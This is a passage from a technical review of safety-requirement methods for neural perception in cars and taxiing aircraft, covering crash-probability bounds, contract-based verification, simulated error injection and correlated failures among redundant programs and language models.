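*The Missing Link* works through one pattern, in which a car approaches a stopped vehicle at 40 km/h and its detector misses the vehicle. The detector, PointPillars, is a neural network that finds objects in laser scans and processes ten scans per second. The test data, from KITTI, cover driving in a small German city on clear summer days.

In normal operation, the car starts to brake about 35 metres from the vehicle and stops 4 metres short of it. The worst moment for an interruption in detection is 19.65 metres from the vehicle, when the car has slowed to about 29 km/h. If the car stops detecting the vehicle there, it may accelerate, reaching 34 km/h after 0.48 seconds with 15.5 metres left. That is almost exactly the distance it needs to stop with its brakes fully applied, so any longer interruption leads to a crash.

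At ten scans per second, 0.48 seconds rounds up to 5 frames. The tracking software adds a margin, because it keeps a vehicle in memory until the detector has missed it in 9 consecutive frames. A crash therefore requires at least 9 + 5 = 14 missed frames. The whole approach lasts about 5.5 seconds, or at most 55 frames. If misses are independent and the detector misses the vehicle in each frame with probability p, the probability of a dangerous sequence is at most

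Σ C(55, k) pᵏ (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 14 to 55.

This calculation is conservative because it counts any 14 misses, even if they are spread out and the tracker would bridge the gaps, and it treats every such sequence as a crash.

The case study has one special perception condition, a crowded scene, which means more than ten objects within 40 metres of the car. All other scenes count as normal. Every test frame showed a vehicle ahead, moving or stopped.

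| | Normal scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate per frame | 0.052 | 0.045 |
| Upper bound on the miss rate (99% confidence) | 0.067 | 0.110 |
| Resulting bound on 14 or more misses in 55 frames | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |
| Upper bound on the share of such scenes | 0.973 | 0.043 |
| Contribution to the total | 1.12 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.86 × 10⁻⁵ |

The contributions add up to about 10⁻⁴ crashes per approach. *The Missing Link* assumes one approach to a stopped vehicle every 500 metres. The car covers 1.11 metres between frames, so 1.11/500, or about 0.0022, of all frames end such an approach. Multiplying this fraction by 10⁻⁴ gives a final bound of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per frame.

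Crowded scenes account for almost 90% of the total, even though they are rare and the detector missed vehicles slightly less often in them. This is because the team tested only 67 crowded frames. Three misses in 67 frames give a miss rate of 0.045, but with so few observations the true rate could plausibly be more than twice as high. The sum of binomial terms then magnifies this uncertainty, because raising p from 0.067 to 0.110 makes 14 misses about 180 times more likely. If the team had tested 1,479 crowded frames and found the same miss rate, the final bound would have been about nine times lower. Collecting more crowded scenes is therefore the easiest way to improve this safety case, and it can be done without retraining the detector.

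### What the bound means on the road

*The Missing Link* states the bound only per frame, which is hard to judge. At 1.11 metres per frame, 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ is roughly one crash per 5,000 kilometres, or one every 125 hours at 40 km/h. No manufacturer could accept that rate, but it is an upper limit on the risk, and most of it comes from the allowance for small samples. With the measured miss rates and shares instead of their upper bounds, the same formula gives about one crash per 850,000 kilometres.

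Both figures assume that misses are independent from frame to frame. This assumption can hide large risks, as the airport sign example showed. Suppose that one stopped vehicle in 10,000 has such an unusual shape that the detector never recognises it. These vehicles alone would add 10⁻⁴ crashes per approach, as much as the entire bound, but would barely affect the average miss rate. *The Missing Link* acknowledges that independence holds only for typical cars and that unusual ones need a separate formula.

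The assumption also makes requirements look surprisingly easy to meet when engineers use the formula to calculate the allowed miss rate from a crash target. To limit crashes with stopped vehicles to one per million kilometres, the detector could miss up to about 5.1% of frames, and to limit them to one per 100 million kilometres, about 3.5%. Cutting the miss rate by about a third would therefore make these crashes a hundred times rarer, which is plausible only if no vehicle is persistently hard to detect.

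The case study also covers only one pattern. The bound for the whole detector is γ_res + 2.2 × 10⁻⁷, where γ_res covers all other crashes caused by misperception. *The Missing Link* doesn't specify γ_res, so although the calculation shows how to connect a frame to a crash, it doesn't establish how safe the detector is overall.

### Dividing an accident rate by distance

*The Missing Link* takes the limit on crashes as given and, in its case study, calculates upwards from measured error rates. Engineers designing a new car need to work downwards from an accident rate that society would accept. ISO 21448 expects manufacturers to define such an acceptance criterion but offers little help in dividing it. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) criticises the standard's approach to quantification and seeks a better-defined way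 to break down the risk.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposition and Quantification of SOTIF Requirements for Perception Systems of Autonomous Vehicles*, attempt the whole calculation for motorway driving. They start with 6.8 × 10⁻⁷ accidents per hour, derived from US accident statistics. They express the risk from each kind of error as the product of four probabilities: that the error occurs, that the traffic situation makes it dangerous, that nobody can prevent the accident, and that the accident causes harm of a given severity. They assume that planning software and brakes contribute almost nothing to the risk, so they allocate the whole budget to perception.

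Yu and colleagues limit the size of errors in an object's position or speed. Their car follows Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules that defines a minimum distance between vehicles. For a car travelling at 130 km/h behind one travelling at 80 km/h, this distance is 109.4 metres. If perception overestimates the distance by 17 metres and the car in front brakes hard, the following car will have 17 metres too little to stop. Braking at 6 m/s², it will hit the other car at about 50 km/h, which Yu and colleagues take as the highest acceptable collision speed. They therefore allow position errors of up to 17 metres and, by a similar calculation, speed errors of up to about 10 km/h.

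These limits are easy to understand and test, but they are generous. A detector that always places cars 15 metres too far away would meet the position requirement and could still cause collisions at nearly 50 km/h. Yu and colleagues don't include such collisions in the risk budget. Once a system meets the limits on position and speed, their calculation covers only missed and phantom objects. They then leave out phantom objects too, because they judge that braking for one carries little risk of collision. They don't account for the driver behind, who may not expect the car to brake.

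For missed objects, the model is Bayesian, which here means that it multiplies the probability of a miss by the probability that the miss is dangerous. Misses were simulated in recorded motorway traffic to count how many led to a collision at each distance. Situations where a miss was dangerous were most common at 25 to 50 metres. An optimisation then chose a limit for each of eight distance bands. It kept the total within the accident budget, let the limits loosen with distance, and minimised the test driving needed to verify them.

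For misses lasting one second, the limit is 5.08 × 10⁻⁶ per hour within 25 metres, 5.87 × 10⁻⁶ at 25 to 50 metres, and 1.56 × 10⁻³ at 175 to 200 metres, which is about 300 times looser than the limit within 25 metres. Setting a separate limit for each distance range avoids the main weakness of an average miss rate, because detecting more of the distant cars cannot compensate for missing near ones.

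### Sharing a requirement with Shapley values

A limit for the whole perception system must still be translated into requirements for its components. Yu and colleagues studied a tracking program that combines detections from a camera and a laser scanner (lidar). To decide how good each detector must be, they use the Shapley value, a concept from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. A player's Shapley value is the average amount the player adds to the gain, over every order in which the players could join.

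Suppose that a tracker misses 5% of cars. Perfect camera detections alone would reduce this to 4.5%, perfect lidar detections alone to 2%, and both together to zero. Fixing the camera reduces the miss rate by 0.5 percentage points if engineers do it first and by 2 points if they do it second, so the camera's Shapley value is the average, 1.25 points. Fixing the lidar reduces the rate by 3 points if done first and 4.5 if done second, which gives a Shapley value of 3.75. The two values add up to the full 5 points.

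The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so Yu and colleagues used a standard approximation. They gradually replaced parts of the detectors' real output on KITTI with correct data, recorded how the tracker's errors changed, and fitted a linear model whose coefficients approximate the Shapley values. The inputs were each detector's miss rate, false-detection rate and box accuracy.

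The lidar had far more effect than the camera on how many objects the tracker missed. Its coefficient for box accuracy was about 25 times the camera's, and its coefficient for miss rate about 8 times. These coefficients were then turned into requirements by an optimisation that penalised inputs more heavily the closer they were to perfection. The requirements allowed the lidar detector to miss 3.49% of objects and the camera detector 9.67%. They also allowed false-detection rates of 68% and 74%, which might make a car brake constantly for objects that aren't there. These rates are presumably so high because the target covered only missed objects, and false detections have little effect on those.

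Yu and colleagues conclude that the tracker then met the target of 5.87 × 10⁻⁶, but the miss rate they report, 1.38 × 10⁻⁴, is more than 23 times the target. Their counts, 89 missed frames in 1,000 runs of 5,793 frames each, imply a lower rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, which is still above the target. The units don't match either, since the target limits one-second misses per hour while the result is a share of single frames. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the component requirements satisfy the system target.

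A linear model is also a poor tool for such small numbers. The tracker's miss rate was 4.8% before any improvement, and the model has to predict when it will fall below 0.0006%. An error of 0.1 percentage points in the fit is about 170 times the target. Shapley values are better suited to showing developers where improvement would help most. They don't show whether the camera and lidar miss the same objects, and Yu and colleagues leave joint failures with shared causes to future research.

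### Tracing requirements for a lane detector

The York lane-keeping study also starts from harmful errors. Its limit of 0.66 metres over 143 consecutive frames excludes small or brief errors in the car's sideways position. Shahbeigi and colleagues wanted to keep such details in the requirements down to the neural network, and to record why each requirement follows from the one above it.

They first consider an ordinary requirement, such as one telling the detector to pass the positions of any visible lane markings to the tracker. This requirement does not specify how accurate the positions must be or how often the detector may be wrong. Their template requires engineers to state the operating context, the quantity to measure, its limit, the number of inputs over which the limit applies, the permitted probability of failure and the confidence needed. A table then links each requirement for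 the network to those for the component, the perception system and the car, and cites the justification for each link.

The component's requirements distinguish errors by their effect. A false marking closer to the car than the real one can shift the calculated centre of the lane and steer the car out of it, while one farther away is less dangerous. Missing a marking matters more the longer the detector fails to see it. The tracker can extrapolate from earlier detections for up to 0.94 seconds, so the detector must not go 94 consecutive frames without a detection.

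The requirements for the network itself use average scores, which omit much of this detail. Besides the accuracy of at least 0.889, Shahbeigi and colleagues require a recall above 0.910, meaning that the network finds more than 91% of real markings, and a precision above 0.995, meaning that fewer than one in 200 reported markings are false. They derived these two limits from the condition that no more than 2.7% of frames contain an error.

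Any network that meets the recall and precision requirements has an accuracy of at least 0.906, so the accuracy requirement of 0.889 is redundant. Meeting all three doesn't guarantee that the network meets the 2.7% limit. On a road where markings are always visible, it could still make errors in about 9.4% of frames. The three requirements also don't limit how long an error lasts, although the perception requirement depends on that.

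The requirement for position has the same weakness. The mean squared error of correctly detected markings must stay below 0.66 metres, a figure taken from the sideways limit. A mean squared error should be in square metres, and it can be low even when some errors are large. If the network placed markings 3 metres off in 5% of frames and perfectly in the rest, its mean squared error would be 0.45, within the limit. At 100 frames per second, the bad frames could include more than 143 in a row, the kind of failure the perception requirement is meant to prevent. Limits on the rate of errors above 0.66 metres and on the length of runs would stay closer to the original hazard.

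Shahbeigi and colleagues divide the operational design domain into smaller domains, for example one for sun and another for rain, and attach a set of network requirements to each. They add domains until the set covers every condition that affects the network. If engineers decide a condition such as air temperature is irrelevant, they must record that decision so a reviewer can challenge it. Shahbeigi and colleagues derive numerical requirements for one of these domains and leave the full method for later work.

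## Can component requirements be computed from a model of the whole system?

*The Missing Link* relies on engineers to identify the dangerous sequences of perception errors, then limits how often those sequences may occur. If engineers have a model of everything in the system except the learned component, a computer can search for those sequences instead. The component is then required to produce only outputs that never lead to harm.

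The method depends on the rest of the system being easier to model than the network. Engineers can describe how a controller steers an aircraft and how the aircraft responds, but nobody can write down how a network estimates position from every possible photograph of a wet taxiway.

### Contracts and weakest assumptions

A contract states what a component guarantees if certain assumptions about its inputs hold. A brake manufacturer might guarantee that a car slows at 6 m/s² when the controller requests full braking, provided the road is dry. If each component's guarantees cover what its neighbours assume, teams can verify the components separately. Computer scientists call this assume-guarantee reasoning.

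Suppose that M₁ is the controller and the vehicle, M₂ is the camera and the network, and P is a safety property, such as staying on the taxiway. The simplest rule has two premises and a conclusion:

- M₁ satisfies P whenever the rest of the system satisfies an assumption A.
- M₂ satisfies A.
- Therefore, M₁ and M₂ together satisfy P.

The assumption A is the requirement on the learned component. "The network is always correct" would usually be sufficient, but no network could meet it. The most useful choice is the weakest assumption, which a component satisfies if and only if the system containing it satisfies P. Any other requirement would reject some safe networks or accept some unsafe ones.

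Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, compute this assumption automatically:

1. They model the controller and the vehicle as a finite set of states with transitions between them, and add an error state for any violation of P.
2. They check that the system is safe with perfect perception. If it isn't, they have to correct the controller first.
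3. They let the network output anything at any time, however wrong.
4. They work backwards from the error state and mark every state that leads to it before the network can produce another output.
5. They forbid every output that leads to a marked state. The remaining output sequences make up the weakest assumption.

The result mentions only positions and outputs. Nobody has to specify in terms of pixels what a taxiway looks like.

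### An aircraft on a taxiway

Păsăreanu and colleagues apply the method to an experimental Boeing system that keeps a taxiing aircraft near the centreline. Its network, TaxiNet, uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading angle. The safety property is that the aircraft stays within 8 metres of the centreline and never turns more than 35 degrees away from it.

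The simplest version of the model divides the taxiway into left, centre and right strips, and the heading into left, straight and right. The network can therefore give nine estimates, each of which the controller converts into a command to turn left, go straight or turn right. A turn from a straight course moves the aircraft one strip sideways.

The table shows the computed condition for the centre and right strips. The rules for the left strip are a mirror image.

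| True position and heading | Safe commands | Permitted estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Centre, straight | Any | All nine |
| Centre, heading right | Turn left or go straight | Six |
| Right, straight | Turn left or go straight | Six |
| Right, heading right | Turn left | Three |

In the last row, the permitted estimates are "right, heading right", "right, straight" and "centre, heading right". Two of them are wrong, but all three make the controller turn left. Developers can test these rules on single labelled images, and the project's industrial partner uses them to help write requirements for the network.

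An aircraft cannot check the rules while taxiing, because it has no access to its true position. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore compute a second condition that refers only to the sequence of estimates, which a run-time monitor can check. This condition has seven states. A finer model with 101 strips has 92,709 states, but the condition derived from it has 301. A laptop computed that condition in 82 seconds.

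The condition is compact because its seven states match the seven combinations of position and heading that the aircraft can reach in the model. The starting point is known and each command has exactly one effect, so the sequence of estimates determines the aircraft's position. On a real taxiway, a gust of wind or a slippery patch could move the aircraft without changing the monitor's state, and the monitor might then permit a turn that takes the aircraft off the taxiway. Engineers could add such disturbances to the model, but the condition would become stricter, and there might be no condition on estimates alone that guarantees safety.

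### Sequences and averages

The same small model shows how a condition on sequences differs from a condition on average accuracy. Suppose the aircraft starts on the centreline, heading straight, and the network processes 1,000 images.

| Wrong estimates | Accuracy | What happens in the model |
|---|---|---|
| "Centre, heading left" in images 100 and 500 | 99.8% | The aircraft leaves the centre strip twice and returns each time |
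| "Centre, heading left" in images 100 and 101 | 99.8% | The aircraft turns too far to the right |
| "Left, heading right" in every image | 0% | The aircraft stays on the centreline |

In the first row, each error makes the controller turn right, which takes the aircraft into the right strip. The next three estimates are correct and bring it back. In the second row, the controller turns right again while the aircraft is already heading right, which breaks the 35-degree limit. Both networks would meet a requirement for 99.8% accuracy, but only the first meets the condition on sequences.

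The third network also satisfies the condition, because its wrong estimate happens to produce the command "go straight". It could give this estimate without using the image. Such a network would be unacceptable in practice, but the condition permits it because nothing in the model pushes the aircraft off course. The weakest assumption is exact only for the modelled system, so a model that omits disturbances can yield a requirement that is far too weak.

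### How often the network breaks the condition

No real network satisfies such a condition all the time, so engineers also need to know how often it fails. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) replaces the camera and TaxiNet with a table of probabilities. For each true position and heading, the table gives the share of test images for which the network produced each estimate. The industrial partner supplied the 11,108 test images. When the aircraft was heading straight, for example, the network estimated "straight" in 67.5% of images, "left" in 30.4% and "right" in 2.1%. The program PRISM combines the table with the models of the controller and aircraft to calculate the probability that the aircraft leaves the safe limits.

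As the taxi run gets longer, the probability that the network breaks the condition approaches 1, though more slowly for a more accurate network. The two studies plot their results, but they also publish their models, so the probabilities can be recalculated. With three strips, the probability that the aircraft breaks one of the limits is about 8% within two images, 22% within four and 49% within ten. The companion study's model, which uses five strips, gives about 1%, 5% and 18% for the same numbers of images.

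Both models use the same network and test images. The difference comes mainly from the grid, because the aircraft must make more wrong turns to leave the taxiway when the strips are narrower. Neither set of figures describes a real aircraft, which would not move a whole strip sideways between two images. Before using the result as a requirement, engineers would have to show that the steps in the model match the aircraft's speed and steering.

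The error model, which matters as much, treats errors in successive images as independent. If every initial wrong turn were followed by another in the same direction, the three-strip model's 8% for two images would become 34%. Păsăreanu and colleagues also assume that the test images represent the conditions in use and that those conditions don't change.

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) studied the same network in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* and showed that the second assumption can hide large differences in risk. They divided the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. The network estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. For an aircraft with at least a 90% probability of starting on the centreline and heading straight, they calculated a worst-case probability of an error over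 40 steps of 3.0% in bright light and 55.1% in the dark. A single table for all images gave 30.7%, which is about ten times too high for bright light and far too low for the dark.

### Injecting errors into a simulation

For a car in traffic, a complete model with a finite number of states is much harder to build. *Simulation Driven Design and Test for Safety of AI Based Autonomous Vehicles* (Singh, Hari and colleagues, 2021) uses a driving simulator instead. At each time step, the simulator has an accurate list of the surrounding objects and their positions and speeds. The researchers add an error to this list, pass the altered list to the planning software and observe whether the car comes too close to anything. The error sequences that never bring the car too close form a region whose boundary the researchers call the "safe contour".

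They then translate the contour into requirements. For localisation, these limit the error along and across the road. For perception, they set the distances ahead of, behind and beside the car within which it must detect objects correctly. Each requirement applies to one scenario, so a car might need precise positioning at a busy junction but not on an empty country road. An engineer can trace every requirement back to a simulated drive that became unsafe without it.

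The search can't cover every case, unlike the computation of a weakest assumption. Ten possible errors at each of 20 time steps already give 10²⁰ sequences. Singh and colleagues suggest ways to reduce the work, such as ignoring physically impossible errors, limiting the search to objects that the car could hit, and simulating only movements instead of realistic images, which could make a simulation 100 to 1,000 times faster.

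They also suggest changing one quantity at a time while keeping the others fixed, but this can miss dangerous combinations. In the taxiing example, the aircraft recovers from any single wrong estimate if the others are correct. A search that injected one error per run would find no danger, although two errors in a row are enough to break the safety limits.

Singh and colleagues describe the method but give no numerical requirements. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) applies error injection at a larger scale, simulating six types of perception error at a junction without traffic lights. It compares 9,661 simulations with injected errors to 8,695 without them. Because the errors enter between perception and control, the method works with any sensor or network. The simulations can show which errors the car tolerates, but engineers need separate evidence of how often a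 real detector makes them.

Simulating the whole system also reveals problems that testing the component alone does not. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, describes an experiment in which simulation exposed several safety violations that offline tests had missed. Singh and colleagues add that requirements derived from a simulator need testing in the real world, because the simulator's inaccuracies may affect them.

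### Necessary and sufficient conditions for a braking car

Engineers who cannot justify a detailed error model can calculate limits that hold without one. In *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020) do this for a car that drives at constant speed along a straight road with occasional stationary obstacles. Its perception system repeatedly estimates the distance to the nearest obstacle, and the car brakes fully as soon as one estimate falls below a threshold longer than the braking distance. The system makes several estimates between the threshold and the last point at which the car can still stop, so the car hits the obstacle only if all of them are too long to trigger braking.

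Nobody knows how the errors in successive estimates depend on each other, so Vaicenavicius and colleagues calculate both a pessimistic and an optimistic limit.

For the pessimistic limit, they note that the probability of all the estimates failing cannot exceed the probability of any particular one failing, so the system only needs to be reliable at one distance within the braking zone. Suppose there is less than one obstacle per 100 kilometres, and the estimate at that distance fails less than once in 1,000 approaches. The car then has fewer than 0.01 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁵ collisions per kilometre, or one per 100,000 kilometres, however the errors depend on one another.

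For the optimistic limit, they assume the errors are independent. Errors tend to cluster, so this is the best case an engineer can reasonably expect. If the car is too dangerous even then, it fails a necessary condition and the manufacturer must improve it.

The gap between the two conditions can be large. Suppose the system makes ten estimates during an approach, each failing with probability q, and the car may hit at most one obstacle in 1,000. The sufficient condition requires q to be at most 0.001. The necessary condition requires only that q¹⁰ be at most 0.001, so q can be as high as 0.5. If q is 0.05, the manufacturer can prove neither that the car is safe nor that it is unsafe. As with the airport signs, only a test of whole approaches can settle the question.

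The pessimistic condition is still practical for some targets. Vaicenavicius and colleagues calculate that engineers would need about 16,000 tests of the perception system and 26,500 kilometres of data on obstacles to demonstrate, with 90% confidence, fewer than one collision per million kilometres. These amounts give the engineers at least an 80% chance of success on each measurement if both true rates are half the permitted ones. Engineers can collect the two datasets separately and reuse the obstacle data when the perception system changes.

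The example leaves out much of ordinary driving. Unnecessary braking counts as harmless, so a system that always reported an obstacle would meet the requirement. Vaicenavicius and colleagues acknowledge that a real analysis must include false detections and following vehicles.

### Contracts for networks that sometimes fail

Some researchers build contracts from a network's measured behaviour. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes a "perception contract" as a set of possible estimates for each situation. The set must include every estimate the real perception system produces, at least in some part of its environment, and the vehicle must remain safe whichever estimate in the set it receives. Earlier studies used data to build such contracts for lane keeping and automated landing.

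A single bound on perception error for all states is often too cautious, because accuracy usually varies between them. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) lets the bound vary with the vehicle's state. It sets the bounds with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses errors on test data to find a limit that new errors will exceed only with a chosen probability.

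Watson and colleagues object that a contract cannot quantify how safe the system is when the network breaks it, so they calculate probabilities instead. To make long journeys manageable, they analyse short stretches under one condition, such as 20 steps in the dark, and combine the results. If the probability of an error in each stretch is at most ε, and each stretch ends in a state from which this limit still applies, the probability of an error over k stretches is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ, whatever their order. Preparing the summaries of these stretches for TaxiNet took about 80 seconds. A conventional calculation for 64 bright stretches in a row took 482 seconds and would have to be repeated for every new sequence.

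Probabilities measured on test images are uncertain. In the companion taxiing study, calculating confidence intervals for the whole system was so slow that the researchers could not get past a four-step horizon within two hours. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) instead put the uncertainty into the model of the detector. They divide the distance to an obstacle into bands and give each band a range of detection probabilities, to allow for the limited number of test images and for differences within the band.

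They tested this on an emergency braking system with YOLO11, a widely used object detector, in the CARLA driving simulator. The car crashed in 330 of 500 runs (66%). Their method's ranges were consistent with this result for every band width they tried. The results from a model that used a single measured probability for each band never contained the true value. The obstacle was always a red Toyota Prius, so the test did not cover unusual vehicles.

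### Combining proofs, assumptions and tests

Engineers rarely have the same kind of evidence for every component. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines contracts supported by mathematical proofs, simulations or stated assumptions, and calculates a probability for the whole system. One example is a simplified emergency braking system that uses the median of three distance estimates, from a radar, a laser sensor and a learned camera system.

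Vin and colleagues assume that the makers of the radar and laser guarantee their accuracy under certain conditions, such as clear air for the laser. When both guarantees apply, the median is accurate whatever the camera reports, because it lies between the two accurate readings or equals one of them. The learned component then needs no requirement. These conditions cover 35% of the simulated cases, so Vin and colleagues could spend all their simulation time on the other 65%. After eight hours, they had shown that the car keeps a safe distance in at least 94.59% of cases, compared with 91.55% without the sensor guarantees. In a second example, a drone flying along a wall, the figure rose from 99.61% to 99.81%.

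A limit of 5.41% on failures is a real improvement, but it is still far from the targets in a typical hazard analysis. More simulation would help only up to a point, because the argument assumes that full braking slows the car as specified with a probability of at least 99%. Even with perfect perception, it can't establish a failure limit below 1% for the whole system.

The proofs are becoming easier to produce. Vin and colleagues spent significant time writing the braking system's proofs by hand, but used Claude Code, an AI coding tool, to write the drone's proofs in a few minutes. A separate program, Lean, checks every proof and rejects invalid ones, including any the AI writes. Lean cannot check whether the contracts describe the real sensors or whether the simulator resembles the real world, and Vin and colleagues leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work.

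*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) checks for that gap in a separate step. It first builds a model of perception from sample runs and calculates the worst-case probability that the system meets its safety property. It then uses data from the environment where the system will operate to check whether the guarantee still holds there.

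## Do redundant models and monitors multiply safety?

A single learned component rarely comes close to the strictest system targets, so many designs add a second one or a monitor. Suppose that two pedestrian detectors each miss one pedestrian in 10,000, and the car brakes if either detects someone. If the misses were independent, both detectors would miss the same pedestrian only once in 100 million encounters. A manufacturer could test each detector separately, which is feasible, and multiply the two miss rates to claim a combined rate too low for any test to confirm.

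This multiplication represents an AND gate, so it has the same weakness as the redundant sensors in the braking function. A second copy of the same network adds nothing, but it is harder to say how much a separately developed network adds.

### Why separate development is not enough

Software engineers faced this question in the 1980s, when some proposed having several teams write the same program separately and using a voter to compare the outputs. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why such programs tend to fail together even if the teams never communicate.

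Their argument rests on the difficulty of each input. Let θ(x) be the probability that a program fails on input x if someone picks it at random from all the programs that teams might write. For neural networks, θ(x) is the share of networks that would fail on x, out of all those that a given training process might produce. The joint failure probability follows in three steps:

1. For a particular input x, two separately developed models both fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x).
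2. Over all inputs, weighted by how often they occur, the joint failure probability is the mean of θ², written E[θ²].
3. The variance of θ is E[θ²] minus the square of its mean, so

P(both fail) = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the product an engineer would calculate by assuming independence. The second is never negative and is zero only if every input is equally difficult. In each row of the table below, a single model fails once in 10,000 inputs.

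| Share of inputs that are difficult | Chance that a model fails on a difficult input | Probability that both models fail | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.01% | 10⁻⁸ | the same |
| 1% | 1% | 10⁻⁶ | 100 times |
| 0.1% | 10% | 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 times |
| 0.01% | 100% | 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 times |

In the third row, the mean is 0.001 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴ and the mean of the squares is 0.001 × 0.1² = 10⁻⁵. The first model fails only on the difficult inputs, where the second model fails 10% of the time. In the last row, the second model adds no protection.

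Adding more models and taking a majority vote reduces failures less than it would if the models failed independently. Eckhardt and Lee considered a hypothetical population of programs with an average failure rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, in which no input makes more than 10% of the programs fail. If failures were independent, a vote among five programs would fail less than once in a billion inputs, but in their model reaching that rate takes 17 programs. Voting can also make failure more likely on inputs that most programs get wrong. If 60% of the programs fail on an input, a single program gets it wrong 60% of the time, a majority of three 65% and a majority of five 68%.

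These results are averages over every pair or group of models that a process might produce. A particular pair might share all of its failures or none. The formula gives engineers a reason to expect overlap, but they still have to measure it for their own two models.

### Making the second design different

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, both programs come from the same process, so the same inputs are difficult for both. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered teams that deliberately use different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B, and the joint failure probability becomes

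P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if inputs that are difficult for one method tend to be difficult for the other. Unlike the variance, it can be negative. If the model from method A fails only at night and the model from method B fails only in low sun, the two never fail together, which is safer than if their failures were independent.

However, two models must share almost no difficult inputs before they fail together as rarely as independent models would. In the case where each model fails 10% of the time on the 0.1% of inputs it finds difficult, the probability that both fail is 10⁻⁵ if they share all their difficult inputs, 5 × 10⁻⁶ if they share half, and 10⁻⁷ if they share 1%. Even 10⁻⁷ is ten times the product of their individual failure probabilities. To reach that product, 10⁻⁸, they can share no more than one difficult input in 1,000.

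The second method must also produce programs that are reliable enough. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, note that a very different but much less reliable second program can make the pair less reliable than two programs built by the better method. They add that in a two-out-of-three vote, diverse methods can be worse than a single method even if all the methods are equally reliable on average.

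Keeping teams apart can also make mistakes in requirements harder to catch. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 because it would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which is important for catching such mistakes. Airbus did use diverse software in its A320, A330 and A340, but their certification did not rely on it.

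### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson ran the best-known test of independence, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They gave one specification to 27 students at two American universities. Each student wrote a program that decides from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were not to discuss the project, and every program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million further tests and compared the outputs with those of a trusted program.

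Six of the programs never failed, and 23 succeeded in more than 99.9% of tests. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests. If failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 such tests. In two tests, eight programs failed at once.

The shared faults were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but can give wrong results because computers have limited precision. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Programmers with different backgrounds still made some of the same mistakes. The common faults that Knight and Leveson analysed first all involved programs from both universities, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several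 faults with others.

Opponents of redundant software often cite this experiment, but it also showed a benefit. Littlewood and colleagues report that systems of three programs voting by majority were on average ten times more reliable than single programs, but some of these systems were considerably less reliable than some single programs. In another experiment they describe, a second version masked about 70% of the first version's failures. Reducing failures by a factor of three or ten is worthwhile, but it is very different from squaring the failure rate.

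### Shared errors in trained models

Trained models have more in common than the students did, because developers use similar architectures and often similar data. The evidence is easiest to get for language models, since public leaderboards record how hundreds of them answered the same questions.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. On one leaderboard of 71 models, pairs of models agreed in this way 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses among the wrong answers. On another, of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. When models vote, two that make the same mistake can outvote a third that is right.

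Using a different architecture or supplier helped only a little. On the larger leaderboard, a shared architecture raised agreement on errors by about 8 percentage points, and a shared developer by about 7. Kim and colleagues did not measure overlap in training data, and a shared developer is only a rough substitute for it. They also found that more accurate models had more errors in common, even after allowing for developer and architecture. This may be because improving models stop making their individual mistakes but still fail on the questions that are difficult for all of them, which would fit Eckhardt and Lee's model.

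More recent measurements point the same way:

- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three different companies. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.
- *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models for rough numerical estimates. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 when extreme values counted for less. Models from the same family did not share detectably more error than others. Mistakes in the answer key explained little of the overlap.
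- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model knew the answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.
- *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) selected groups of models for their diversity. These groups repeated the same wrong answer slightly less often than groups of similar ability, but the difference could have been due to chance.

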